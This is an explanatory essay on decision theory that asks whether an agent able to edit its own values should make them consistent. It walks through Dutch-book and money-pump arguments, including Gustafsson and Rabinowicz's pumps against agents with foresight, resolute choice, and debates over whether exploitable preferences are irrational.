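# Should an agent that can edit its own values make them consistent? The Dutch-book argument and its critics

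## The question and the kinds of inconsistency

Dutch-book arguments belong to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Each starts from a defect in an agent's beliefs or preferences and describes a trader who could exploit it to take the agent's money with certainty, offering only deals the agent is happy to accept. One version concludes that an agent able to edit its own values should make them consistent, because inconsistent values let others take its resources through trades it accepts or through blackmail (threatening harm in order to extract a payment). Critics hold that some inconsistency is worth keeping because it comes with a wider range of perspectives.

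A short conversation illustrates the disagreement. One speaker values a broad and flexible outlook well above internal consistency, and quotes Walt Whitman in support: "I am large, I contain multitudes." A second speaker grants that humans cannot change themselves very much, but asks about a being that could choose its values freely. The second speaker thinks that such a being's indifference to consistency would look like indifference to logic, and would leave it open to Dutch booking and blackmail. The first speaker concedes the exposure to Dutch books and calls it a failing, but not a high priority to fix. The first speaker also allows that breadth might matter less to a being that could rewrite itself easily, much as doing logarithms in one's head matters less to someone with a calculator.

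The second speaker has given two reasons, and one could hold without the other. The comparison with logic would make inconsistent values a mistake even in a world without traders, whereas the point about Dutch books depends on what somebody could do to the agent. A weaker reason, which the second speaker does not use, is that many people simply like being consistent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers why anyone should systematize their ethics if they are an anti-realist, someone who thinks that no moral facts exist apart from what people care about. He finds two common answers unsatisfying: a brute preference for values with a tidy structure, and the wish to avoid exploitation. The conversation above shows the trouble with the brute preference. The first speaker admits to having it but has a stronger preference for breadth, and if consistency were only a taste, the discussion could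 end there.

### Values, preferences and two ways to lose money

In this dispute, a value is something an agent cares about for its own sake and that shapes how it ranks outcomes, as opposed to something it wants only as a means. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of somebody who wants chocolate, and therefore wants to drive to the supermarket, and therefore wants the car keys. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, the person stops wanting the drive and the keys but likes chocolate as much as before. The change came from new information, so it isn't an inconsistency and there is no value to edit.

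Most people seem to have several values of this kind. Clearer Thinking, a website that offers a test of intrinsic values (its term for values held for their own sake), had 2,106 people rate 92 candidates, with a separate answer for things they valued only for their effects. It concludes that most people have more than one intrinsic value. The sample includes only people who chose to take the test and finished it, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the general finding would be hard to doubt even without them.

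A preference is an agent's ranking of one outcome above another, all things considered. Several values can shape one preference. For example, a person who cares about friendship, quiet and money may prefer a small dinner to a large party after weighing all three. A trader can exploit an agent's values only through its preferences, because the agent accepts or refuses each swap according to them. An argument that an agent should edit its values to avoid exploitation therefore has to show that those values produce preferences a trader can exploit.

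A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it will stay dry. It would then pay £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and £0.60 for a ticket that pays £1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who knows the agent's odds but nothing about the weather can sell it both tickets for £1.20, and the agent will collect exactly £1 whatever happens. In general, if the agent's probabilities for two outcomes are *p* and *q*, and exactly one of the outcomes must happen, the bookmaker can guarantee a profit of *p* + *q* − 1 pounds by selling both tickets when the sum is above 1, or 1 − *p* − *q* pounds by buying both when it is below 1. The agent avoids a guaranteed loss only if the sum is exactly 1.

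A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent, by its own preferences, to pay for what it could have kept for free. It does not require uncertainty. In Carlsmith's words, the agent's actions "take you back to where you started, but with less money". The simplest pump charges an agent with circular preferences a small fee for each swap around the circle.

People often use "Dutch book" loosely for both, as the two speakers do. This is usually harmless, but it can mislead in the case of a self-editing agent. The agent with the rain tickets simply wants more money rather than less, and its trouble lies in its probabilities. It needs to correct its beliefs, because editing its values wouldn't help unless it stopped caring about money. When the argument is about inconsistent values, the relevant threat is the money pump. Whether an agent is exploitable (open to a money pump or a Dutch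 book) depends on which kind of inconsistency it has.

### Four things called inconsistency

The same quarrel turns up in ordinary talk about integrity, where "inconsistent" can mean several things. The philosopher Tibor Machan (2006) observed that people prize keeping their values consistent and standing up for them. They also plead divided loyalties and conflicting goals, he noted, and complain that a demand for consistency is unrealistic or even dogmatic. He took this plea to be the theme of Sidney Hook's book *Pragmatism and the Tragic Sense of Life*. One of his examples is political representatives who want both to cut government spending and to increase it. It is not obvious what is wrong with these representatives, because the description could fit four different conditions. They may care about both thrift and public services, vote one way in spring and another in autumn, be unable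 to say which of two budgets is better, or rank three budgets in a circle. An argument that works against one of these conditions may have no force against the others.

Circular preferences, in which an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, are the clearest case. They can come from a sensible-looking rule as well as from carelessness. For example, a tenant comparing three flats on rent, space and the journey to work can end up with circular preferences by preferring, in each pair, whichever flat is better on two of the three counts.

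| | Rent | Space | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | cheapest | smallest | middling |
| Flat B | middling | largest | longest |
| Flat C | dearest | middling | shortest |

Flat A beats flat B on rent and journey. Flat B beats flat C on rent and space. Flat C beats flat A on space and journey. The tenant can defend each comparison, yet for every flat there is another the tenant would rather have. This circle comes from the rule of preferring whichever flat wins on two of the three counts, not from caring about rent, space and journey. The tenant could remove it by switching to a different rule, such as giving each count a weight and adding up the scores, and still care about all three.

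Other agents have no circular preferences but cannot rank some of their options. Suppose a nurse has two offers, a hospital post in her home town and a research post abroad, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £500 a year for the hospital post would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither with the extra £500, she has what decision theorists call a preferential gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. She might know everything relevant about both posts and still have no ranking.

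A conflict of values is different again, and is probably what people most often mean when they say they contain multitudes. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and that morning his father falls ill. He cares about keeping his word and about looking after his family, and he cannot act fully on both. He may still know exactly what to do. He goes to his father, apologizes to his friend, and feels bad about it. His values conflict, but his preference is definite, so a trader could not exploit it.

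Finally, an agent's values may change over time. A woman of twenty-five cares about adventure for its own sake and hardly at all about having a settled home. At forty she cares about the home and has lost interest in adventure. Her values might be consistent at each age, but they are inconsistent across the two. Such changes can be hard to distinguish from changes in belief. A medieval villager enjoyed watching cats burn, and his descendant is horrified by it. Perhaps the descendant has a value that the villager lacked. Or perhaps both cared about suffering, but the villager did not believe that cats suffer in any way that mattered, in which case they differ in belief, as with the news about the chocolate.

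Values can also change much faster than that. Astral Codex Ten's *My Heart Of Hearts* argues for consistency with the example of a father who should not let passing emotions move him between loving his children and wanting to strangle them. On this account, everybody has moral impulses, and consistency turns them into principles that others can trust. This reason for keeping values steady does not involve traders. It is strongest against values that change with mood. The woman who over fifteen years came to prefer a home has principles at both ages, so it is less clear what she should do differently under this argument.

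### What decision theorists mean by consistency

In decision theory, calling an agent "consistent" usually means, more narrowly, that its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Under this theory, a rational agent ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their possible outcomes, measured on a single numerical scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its standard form in the 1940s. It is usually presented with four axioms, which apply to both outcomes and gambles over outcomes.

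- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order. An agent that prefers a trip to the coast to a trip to the lakes should also prefer a coin toss between the coast and staying at home to a coin toss between the lakes and staying at home.
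- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p*, greater than 0 and less than 1, at which it is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if it attached a number to each outcome and picked the option with the highest average. Continuity lets us work out the numbers. Suppose the coast has a value of 1 and home has a value of 0. If the agent is indifferent between the lakes for certain and a 70% chance of the coast (with home otherwise), the lakes have a value of 0.7. The agent should then choose the lakes over an even chance of coast or home, which has an average of 0.5.

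Independence is the axiom that people most readily break without noticing. Many would rather have £3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of £4,000, but would also rather have a 20% chance of £4,000 than a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain £3,000 to prefer the 25% chance of £3,000 too. Continuity fails for an agent that would not accept any risk of death, however tiny, for a small gain. People sometimes claim to be like this, but they accept such a risk when they cross the road to buy a newspaper.

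The four everyday kinds of inconsistency differ in which of these axioms they violate, if any. Circular preferences violate transitivity, and preferential gaps violate completeness. A conflict of values does not by itself violate any axiom, and the son who went to his father can satisfy all four. Changing values need not violate any either, because the axioms constrain an agent's preferences at one time and don't address whether it should have the same preferences next year. The claim that inconsistent values are exploitable therefore has to be tested separately for each kind. A successful money pump against the tenant would not show that the nurse, the son or the traveller who settled down has anything to fix.

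It also follows that a consistent agent can have many values. It could have ninety, give each some weight, and satisfy every axiom. Clearer Thinking recommends roughly this when it advises people to look for the right balance among their intrinsic values and not to treat any of them as worthless. But the agent could also satisfy the axioms by deleting eighty-nine of its values and ranking everything by the one that remained. Minding Our Way's *You're allowed to be inconsistent* warns against a human version of this, "False Consistency", in which people override half of their concerns to reach a decision they can defend. Its example is scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel about as strongly about a harm to a few people as about the same harm to thousands. The essay approves of training the part of oneself that does not grasp large numbers to accept decisions based on arithmetic, but not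 of forcibly suppressing it. The four axioms don't distinguish between these methods, because they apply only to the agent's final ranking and not to what it gave up to get there.

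## How an agent with circular preferences is exploited

Circular preferences are the easiest of the four kinds of inconsistency for a trader to exploit. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the best-known example in 1955, crediting Norman Dalkey, and Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In the example, a university dean has three contracts on his desk and has already offered contract A to a candidate.

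| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | full professor | $5,000 |
| B | associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | assistant professor | $6,000 |

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C because in each pair the grander title costs her only $500 a year. But she prefers C to A because C pays $1,000 a year more, and she won't give up that much for a title. Each of her comparisons is easy to defend, as the tenant's were.

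The dean offers to replace contract A with C, which she prefers, and she pays him $20 for the exchange. He then offers B, which she prefers to C, and she pays another $20. Then he offers A again, which she prefers to B, and she pays a third $20. She now has the contract she started with and has lost $60, and the dean is already offering C again.

Only the last payment matters to the argument. If the dean had made the first two exchanges without paying, she would still have paid $20 for a contract she could have kept for free.

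She loses the money because she treats every exchange as if it were her last. Having a plan may not help. Suppose she looks over everything she could end up with, settles on B as acceptable, and makes the two exchanges that lead to it. Once she has B, the dean offers her A for $20. She prefers having A and paying $20 to keeping B, so she drops the plan and pays. Gustafsson calls this naive choice, in which the agent picks a plan that looks good without asking whether she will stick to it.

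### How foresight defeats the dean

An obvious objection is that the candidate should see what the dean is doing. Replying that dishonest traders often surprise people doesn't answer it. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) points out that even a fully rational agent can lose to someone who knows more, so such a loss is no evidence about her preferences. To show that her preferences are at fault, we have to suppose that she knows the whole series of offers in advance and still loses.

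An agent who knows this can use backward induction. She works out what she would do at the last choice, takes that as given when considering the choice before it, and continues back to the start. Suppose the dean charges $20 for each exchange and stops as soon as she refuses one. Suppose also that payments this small never change which of two contracts she prefers.

1. At the last offer she would have B and would already have paid $40. She prefers A to B, so she would pay another $20 and finish with A, $60 poorer.
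2. At the offer before that, she would have C and would have paid $20. She knows that if she moved to B she would go on to A. Her real choice is therefore between C at a cost of $20 and A at a cost of $60. She prefers C to A even when they cost the same, so she would refuse.
3. At the opening offer, she knows that she would stop at C. Her real choice is between C at a cost of $20 and A for nothing. She prefers C, so she pays.

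She ends up as an assistant professor who has paid $20 once, which she prefers to being a full professor who has paid nothing, so the dean has sold her something she wanted.

Rabinowicz shows that no pump of this design can exploit an agent with foresight, no matter how many contracts it uses or how many times it repeats the cycle. She can always keep what she has by refusing the first offer, and she correctly predicts where she will finish if she accepts. She therefore accepts only if she prefers that outcome to what she has. The philosopher Edward McClennen had concluded in 1990 that foresight protects an agent from money pumps, and Rabinowicz had argued the same in 1995.

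### Pumps that catch an agent with foresight

In 2000 Rabinowicz published a money pump that works even on an agent with foresight. In this version, the dean calls the candidate in exactly three times and each time offers her the next contract in the circle for $20. Unlike in the original pump, if she refuses, he repeats the same offer at the next meeting. Her final contract and the total she pays depend only on how many times she accepts.

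| Number of exchanges | Result |
|---|---|
| none | A, nothing paid |
| one | C, $20 paid |
| two | B, $40 paid |
| three | A, $60 paid |

She prefers every result in this table to the one directly above it. At the final meeting she would accept the offer, whichever contract she had, because no more offers would follow. She knows this at the middle meeting, so accepting there leads to one more exchange than refusing does, and she prefers the result with one more exchange. The same is true at the opening meeting, where accepting leads to three exchanges and refusing leads to two. She therefore accepts every time and pays $60 to get back to A. She foresees all of this, but refusing an offer would only leave her one step earlier in the circle, with a contract she likes less.

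This reasoning has a weak point. To decide about the opening offer, the candidate has to predict what she would do after each possible answer, including the wrong one, and someone who has just made one mistake may well make another. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the opening offer, she would behave erratically, refuse the next two and finish with C. If she refused it, she would accept the next two and finish with B. She prefers B to C even if B costs $20 more, so refusing is rational and accepting would be a mistake. Her view of herself is coherent, because she expects to behave irrationally only after making that mistake. To rule out this case, the argument would have to assume that a rational agent keeps trusting her own rationality even after she has behaved irrationally, and it is hard to see why she should.

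*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a case of self-defeating behaviour that does not need this assumption. But the agent in that case only passes up a bonus she could have had for free. Nobody takes anything from her, and Rabinowicz still believed that real exploitation required the contested assumption.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) showed that it does not. In the paper's Upfront Money Pump, the exploiter asks for the money at the beginning. The candidate has contract A. The dean tells her that he will make up to three offers and that the meeting ends as soon as she accepts one. If she refuses all three, she keeps A without paying.

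| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result she expects if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $20 to keep A | A, $20 paid | B | accept |
| Exchange A for B | B | C | accept |
| Exchange A for C | C | A | accept |

Backward induction starts from the bottom row. If the candidate reached the offer of C, she would take it, because she prefers C to A. She knows this, so at the offer of B she would in effect be choosing between B and C, and she would take B. She knows this too, so at the opening offer she is in effect choosing between B and paying $20 to have A. She prefers A to B by more than $20, so she pays. The dean gains $20 without giving up either of the other contracts.

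Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can defend this result without assuming anything about what the candidate does after a mistake, because each acceptance ends the meeting. They argue by contradiction. Suppose it were rational for her to refuse the opening offer. She would then reach the offer of B without having made a mistake, so she would still be rational and still trust herself. Suppose it were rational to refuse B as well. She would then reach the offer of C, again without a mistake, and would take it. But if she could foresee this when offered B, she should have taken B, which she prefers to C. So refusing B is not rational, and she would take B if she got that far. But then she should not have refused the opening offer, because she prefers paying $20 for A to having B. This contradicts the supposition that refusing the opening offer was rational.

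This pump would not exploit a shortsighted candidate, however. She would refuse to pay for a contract she already had, refuse to exchange A for B because she prefers A, and accept C. The dean's original scheme exploits shortsighted candidates but not those who look ahead. A trader using either scheme would therefore need to know whether his victim looks ahead, as well as what she prefers. The pump with repeated offers works on both kinds of agent, although against the farsighted one it relies on the contested assumption about trust.

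Dougherty, in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, tries to exploit both without any predictions. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, explains the idea with pies. An agent prefers apple to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple, and starts with one of each. Whatever it does, it will be offered three swaps at 10 cents each: a cherry pie for a blueberry, a blueberry for an apple, and an apple for a cherry. The agent considers each swap an improvement, whether or not it makes the other two. If it accepts all three, it has the same pies as before and 30 cents less. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz object, this works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's preference for one more apple pie does not depend on how many it already has. It would not work on the candidate, who can hold only one post.

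The upfront pump has no such restriction, and it extends to circles of any length with one more offer for each added step. Rabinowicz describes how a long circle can arise. Each time a walker cuts across a lawn, he saves some time and does damage nobody can see. At every step he prefers to cross once more, but he thinks a lawn ruined by many crossings is worse than one he never crossed.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a ruinous version of their pump. The agent is first offered the chance to keep A for $1,000,000.02. If it refuses, it is offered B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on. The price drops by a cent each time, and the last three offers are A for three cents, B for two cents and C for one cent. If the agent refuses every offer, it keeps A for nothing. But it would pay one cent for C at the end, because it prefers C to A. Knowing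 this, it would pay two cents for B one step earlier, and three cents for A one step before that. The same reasoning applies at every earlier offer, so the agent accepts the first one and pays over a million dollars for something it could have kept by refusing just over a hundred million offers.

The ruinous version works only if the agent's preferences stay circular, despite a one-cent difference in price, however much she has already lost. The candidate's probably wouldn't. If she owed a million dollars, she would care far more about salary than titles and would rank the three contracts by pay. A circle that comes from balancing money against something else may well disappear when the sums get large. Gustafsson does not think the amount matters, because any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough to signal irrationality. But the amount does matter to an agent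 that wants consistent values in order to protect its resources, and such an agent should not assume that every circle puts a million dollars at risk.

### What the argument assumes

*Money-Pump Arguments* lists the premises that take us from the upfront pump to the conclusion that circular preferences are irrational. In plain terms, they are:

- A strict preference is worth some small payment. If an agent prefers A to B, there is some loss so small that the agent would still prefer A with that loss to B.
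- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- A rational agent uses backward induction, at least at choices that it can reach without having made a mistake.
- Past options do not bear on present choice. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- The series of offers is possible.
- If there is any possible situation in which certain preferences force an agent to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational everywhere.

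The agent must also keep the same preferences throughout. A later section discusses whether it could escape by editing its values.

The premise about small payments addresses an agent that claims to have circular preferences but prefers never to pay for anything. If it would not pay even a cent to get A instead of B, we might wonder whether it really preferred A. Some agents may care only about things that come in indivisible lumps, so even the smallest possible loss is too big. For them, Gustafsson suggests replacing the payment with a small chance of a payment. The exploiter then profits only some of the time, but still risks nothing. He also notes that the payment need not be money. An agent that does not care about money does nothing irrational by giving it away, so the exploiter has to take something the agent wants to keep.

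Hedden objects to the idea that paying for what one could have kept is irrational. In his view, an agent's options at any moment are only the decisions it can make at that moment. When the dean makes the opening offer, the candidate can decide whether to accept it, but not what she will do about C later. So "refuse all three" isn't one of her options, and nobody can blame her for not taking it. He compares her selves at different times to the two suspects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet, although neither has been irrational.

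Gustafsson replies that the suspects get into trouble because they want different things, whereas the candidate has the same preferences at every offer. Her circular preferences are the only reason she cannot rely on herself to keep refusing. He seems right about the source of the trouble, since she could easily refuse every offer if we gave her a ranking with A at the top. But something that causes a predictable loss may not be a defect of reason. Rabinowicz, who invented or helped to invent the money pumps that work even on agents with foresight, doubted in 2000 that exploitability alone could prove such a defect.

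The final premise on the list turns a loss in one imaginary meeting into a verdict on the agent's preferences in all circumstances, even if nobody ever tries to exploit it. Gustafsson explicitly does not claim that such offers are likely, or that non-circular preferences are useful to have. His conclusion therefore differs from the advice to the self-editing agent, which was about protecting its resources. An agent moved only by that advice would want to know how often it would face such offers.

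### Keeping to a plan

If the candidate decides to refuse every offer and then does so, she leaves with contract A and all her money. McClennen made the best-known case for this way of choosing, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it even where it would otherwise choose differently. McClennen thought this a better policy than backward induction. His *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) sets out several plausible-looking conditions from which the principles of ordering and independence follow, and argues that these conditions may conflict.

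To see the appeal of resolute choice, imagine two candidates with the same circular preferences, facing the same upfront offers. One reasons backward and pays $20 to keep A, while the other resolves to refuse every offer and keeps A for nothing. Before, during and after the meeting, both prefer keeping A for free to paying to keep it, so the resolute candidate has done better by a standard they share. The other paid because she expected to give in to a later offer. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, a chapter on McClennen's theory, he was willing to regard weakness of will as a sign of imperfect rationality, and the candidate who pays the dean to protect her from her own next decision looks a little like someone with a weak will.

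One difficulty is how she should choose a plan. If she can keep to any plan she likes, she might do better to turn down the first two offers and take C, which she prefers to A. But she could also have B, which she prefers to C, and she prefers A to B. For every contract she could have for free, there is another free one she prefers. Rabinowicz therefore distinguishes benign circles, where the agent can still regard some options as worth choosing when it sees them all together, from vicious ones, where it cannot. The resolute reply works for an agent with a benign circle, since any plan that avoids the payment will do. It is less help to an agent with a vicious circle, which has no rational way to settle on a plan.

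Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, thinks the real fault in circular preferences is that whatever a person chooses, he would rather have something else. Levy imagines the person in the dean's story choosing once from all three contracts, with no exchanges on offer. The fault remains, and resoluteness can't help because there is nobody to resist.

Gustafsson objects instead that resolute choice sounds worse once one spells out how it works. On the most straightforward of the several accounts he distinguishes, the resolute agent acts against its own preference at the moment of choice. By the dean's final offer, the candidate has refused twice. She has A and can exchange it for C at no charge, and all things considered, she prefers C. Her plan was meant to avoid paying $20, but the dean will not ask for the money again. If she refuses C now, she gets something she likes less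 and gains nothing by it. Gustafsson concludes that refusing would be irrational.

A defender of McClennen could answer that the agent reached this point without paying only because she was prepared to refuse here. Gustafsson grants that this may be a compelling reason when she adopts the plan, since the alternative then is to pay the dean. But he denies that it is still a reason at the final offer, where the alternative is to have C for free. I may be right to make a promise and have no further use for it once it has served its purpose. Whether one accepts Gustafsson's objection depends largely on whether one thinks rationality applies to choices one at a time or to whole plans. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz holds that nobody can exploit a resolute agent, but that rationality does not require resoluteness, because it applies to choices one at a time.

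In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed a less demanding policy called self-regulation. The agent avoids, where it can, any option that may lead to a result it would never have chosen from the full list. The candidate would never choose A with a $20 charge from a list that also included A without one, so she refuses the dean's opening offer. After that she can follow her preferences and take B. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still shows her refusal to be irrational. Ahmed replies that she has avoided exploitation even if her refusal was irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant to his question of what rationality requires. But avoiding exploitation is what matters most to an agent that is considering whether to edit its values to protect its resources.

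Self-regulation does not always protect the agent. Gustafsson constructs another pump for agents that use it, which we can adapt to the dean's example. The candidate has a lottery ticket that gives her an equal chance of each contract. After the draw, the dean will offer to exchange the contract she wins for the one she prefers to it, and will charge $40. She knows that she would accept whichever contract she won, so she would end up with the same equal chances as before and $40 less. Before the draw, the dean offers to cancel the later exchange for $20. Both results are worse than keeping the ticket and refusing to deal, so self-regulation gives her no basis for choosing between them. She prefers losing $20 to losing $40, so she pays. Only an agent that could also refuse the later exchange would keep all its money.

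Resolute choice could also mean that once the agent has adopted a plan, it can no longer deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this implausible as a description of ordinary planning. The candidate who has decided to refuse everything can still say yes. Some agents may be able to bind themselves, for example by signing an enforceable contract with a third party, but then the description of the case should have included this additional option. Gustafsson points out that using it could have a price, and that if the price is high enough, the agent will prefer to pay the exploiter.

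This is enough for his purposes, because he needs only one possible situation in which the agent is exploited. Exploitation is less worrying for an agent that can bind itself cheaply. If binding costs the candidate $5, she will pay that rather than give the dean his $20, but if it costs $30, she will give him the $20. She never loses more than binding would cost, so if it is free she loses nothing. Hedden agrees that a rational agent that knows it can bind itself will not make a series of choices it would rather avoid.

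Gustafsson also considers the replies that an agent might revise its preferences when it adopts a plan, and that it might care whether it has stuck to the plan. The second reply treats "A after breaking my plan" as a different outcome from "A", which raises the problem of what may count as a different outcome.

### Agents with a memory

Some readers object that the whole argument depends on agents with no memory, because it assumes that past options don't affect present choices. According to a comment on the forum post *a confusion about preference orderings*, one substantive assumption of the money pump is that past trades don't affect whether the agent now wants the slightly worse version of what it had. The candidate in the original story might well object to paying $20 for contract A when she remembers having it for free ten minutes earlier.

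The premise lets her remember every exchange and refusal, but those memories give her a reason to act only if they bear on what she can still get. When the dean offers A for the last $20, the free contract is already gone. She can have B, or she can pay and have A, which she prefers. Gustafsson regards the lost chance to keep A for free as a sunk cost. Most of us would think it silly to get soaked rather than buy an umbrella just because we had left a good one at home. If refusing would teach the dean to stop trying, she might have a reason to refuse, but that reason would concern her future dealings with him, which the premise allows her to consider.

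Memory also doesn't directly help in the upfront pump, because at the opening offer there are no earlier exchanges to remember. The candidate needs assurance that, two offers later, she will still refuse. She has to remember her plan to carry it out, but remembering it isn't enough. If she would take C even while remembering the plan, she will foresee this at the start and pay.

An agent could, however, use its memory to refuse anything that it ranks below something it has already had. Under this rule the candidate would never pay to return to contract A, because A with a payment is worse than A without one. In the dean's original scheme she would exchange A for C and then refuse B, because she ranks B below A. In the upfront pump she would refuse to pay, refuse B and take C. The rule has an advantage over a plan, because she would not need to know the offers in advance. But she would sometimes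 have to turn down a contract she preferred to the one she had, as when she has C and refuses B, so Gustafsson's objection to acting against one's preference applies to her too. She would keep her circular preferences and her money, but within any one series of exchanges she would act as if her preferences were not circular. Her choices would look like those of someone who ranks C first, A second and B third if she starts with A, or A first, B second and C third if she starts with B.

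## Whether exploitable values are faulty in the way contradictory beliefs are

If losing money is the only thing wrong with the candidate's circular preferences, she can avoid the problem by refusing anything worse than what she has already had. But the second speaker in the opening conversation compared not caring about consistency to not caring about logic. Two contradictory beliefs are a mistake even if nobody profits from them. If circular preferences are the same kind of mistake, the candidate still has something to fix even if she avoids losing money.

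The comparison is as old as the Dutch book argument. Frank Ramsey, who introduced the idea in 1926, wanted a logic for degrees of belief. If a person's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, he wrote, their choice would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd. He added that a cunning bettor could make such a person lose whatever happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, this passing remark has caused considerable debate about what Ramsey meant to show. Schwarz, in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument*, knew of no satisfactory statement of the argument.

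### Forecast or symptom

The Dutch book is a poor forecast of losses, though some people treat it as one. The agent that gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 60% chance can decline to bet, and it may never meet a bookmaker who knows its odds. It might even profit, since if it sells both tickets at £0.60, it collects £1.20 and pays out £1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls the argument from such gains a "Czech Book" argument, and its conclusion is that one ought to break the laws of probability. He also found that the two arguments no longer cancel out if agents are assumed to accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. An agent that thinks rain and dry weather equally likely will then make the same 20p by selling both tickets, but will not buy both at a loss.

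Circular preferences can also be profitable. A generous dean could pay the candidate to move from A to B, again to move from B to C, and a third time to move from C back to A. If each payment made up for moving to a contract she liked less, she would end up with her original contract and a profit.

Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, defends a different reading, which he credits largely to Brian Skyrms, on which the loss is only a symptom of valuing the same thing in two ways. The two rain tickets together are worth exactly £1 whatever the weather, but the agent would pay £1.20 for them and only £1 for a pound coin. A bookmaker can exploit this by selling the pound at the high price and, in effect, buying it back at the low one, but the agent's valuations are inconsistent even if no bookmaker does so. Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency, and writes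 that objections about the scarcity of cunning bettors "attack the drama, but not the situation it illustrates". He thinks hardly any principle is more secure than the one this inconsistency breaks, so he does not try to derive that principle from the agent's other goals.

Armendt also allows that a divided mind may be a minor flaw, and that large enough rewards could make it worth having. The first speaker takes a similar view of being open to Dutch books. An agent could accept Armendt's whole argument and still have more urgent things to do than make its values consistent.

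The argument also requires that the two things the agent values differently really are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He would stake $2 on either of two bets that might win him the price of a newspaper, but he would not take both and risk having to walk home. He has good reason to value the pair differently from the two bets taken singly. Some people also break the laws of probability without giving the same thing two different values. On the stricter versions of those laws, every necessary truth has a probability of 1, so anyone who is only 95% sure of Fermat's Last Theorem breaks them.

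Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, doubts that the fault in such beliefs has much to do with preferences. Someone who is more confident of eating sausages tonight than of eating sausages or fish has made a mistake, and Christensen thinks it would be a mistake even for a being with beliefs but no preferences. In his version of the argument, a person who is two-thirds sure of something has reason, other things being equal, to regard 2 to 1 as fair odds on it, whether or not she would ever bet. If her beliefs justify a set of odds that would guarantee a loss, the odds are defective, and therefore so are the beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that beliefs justify odds only in combination with a view of what the winnings are worth, so the defect may lie in the combination. Whoever is right, Christensen's version cannot help the second speaker, because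 it preserves the comparison with logic by leaving preferences out.

### Whether the candidate has a divided mind

The candidate ranks A against B, B against C and C against A, each in only one way, so it is not obvious that she gives the same thing two different values. Ramsey's complaint that the choice depends on how the options are offered fits her better. Suppose the dean lets her choose between two of the contracts, and then between the one she chose and the third, all without charge. The contract she ends up with depends on the order in which he offers them.

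| First choice | Contract offered next | Result if she looks only at the present choice | Result if she looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | C | C | B |
| B or C | A | A | C |
| C or A | B | B | A |

In the top row, for example, a farsighted candidate knows that if she picks A she will later exchange it for C. She prefers B to C, so she picks B and keeps it. Foresight changes her results, but they still depend on the dean's order. Someone who ranked A first, B second and C third would finish with A whatever the order. The candidate's preferences therefore have the feature that Ramsey called absurd, and showing this requires no payments.

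Exploitability is a less reliable symptom. Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009) discusses Christensen's example of a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman knows tonight that she will have taken it by tomorrow. Tonight she would sell, for a penny, a ticket that pays £1 if she can fly, and tomorrow she would buy it back for 99p. Anyone who knows about the drug, as she does, can make 98p from her. Yet her beliefs tonight are sensible, including her distrust of tomorrow's. Briggs says that such a Dutch book reveals only self-doubt, which is less blameworthy than incoherence. The candidate who pays $20 upfront to keep contract A also distrusts her later self, but her preferences don't change between offers, so she already has the preferences she distrusts.

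### From one possible situation to all of them

According to the last premise of Gustafsson's argument, preferences that are irrational in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. He defends this premise on the grounds that rationality doesn't depend on luck. If two candidates have the same circular preferences, but one meets the scheming dean and the other is hired by an honest one, it would be odd to call only the first irrational, since they differ only in whom they met. We treat beliefs the same way. A man who thinks a shop is both open and shut is confused even if he never acts on those beliefs.

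But someone could agree that if either candidate is irrational, both are, and still conclude that neither is. Hedden, who denies that the dean's victim has done anything wrong, could say this. The premise only extends a judgment about one situation to the others, and the other premises have to establish that judgment.

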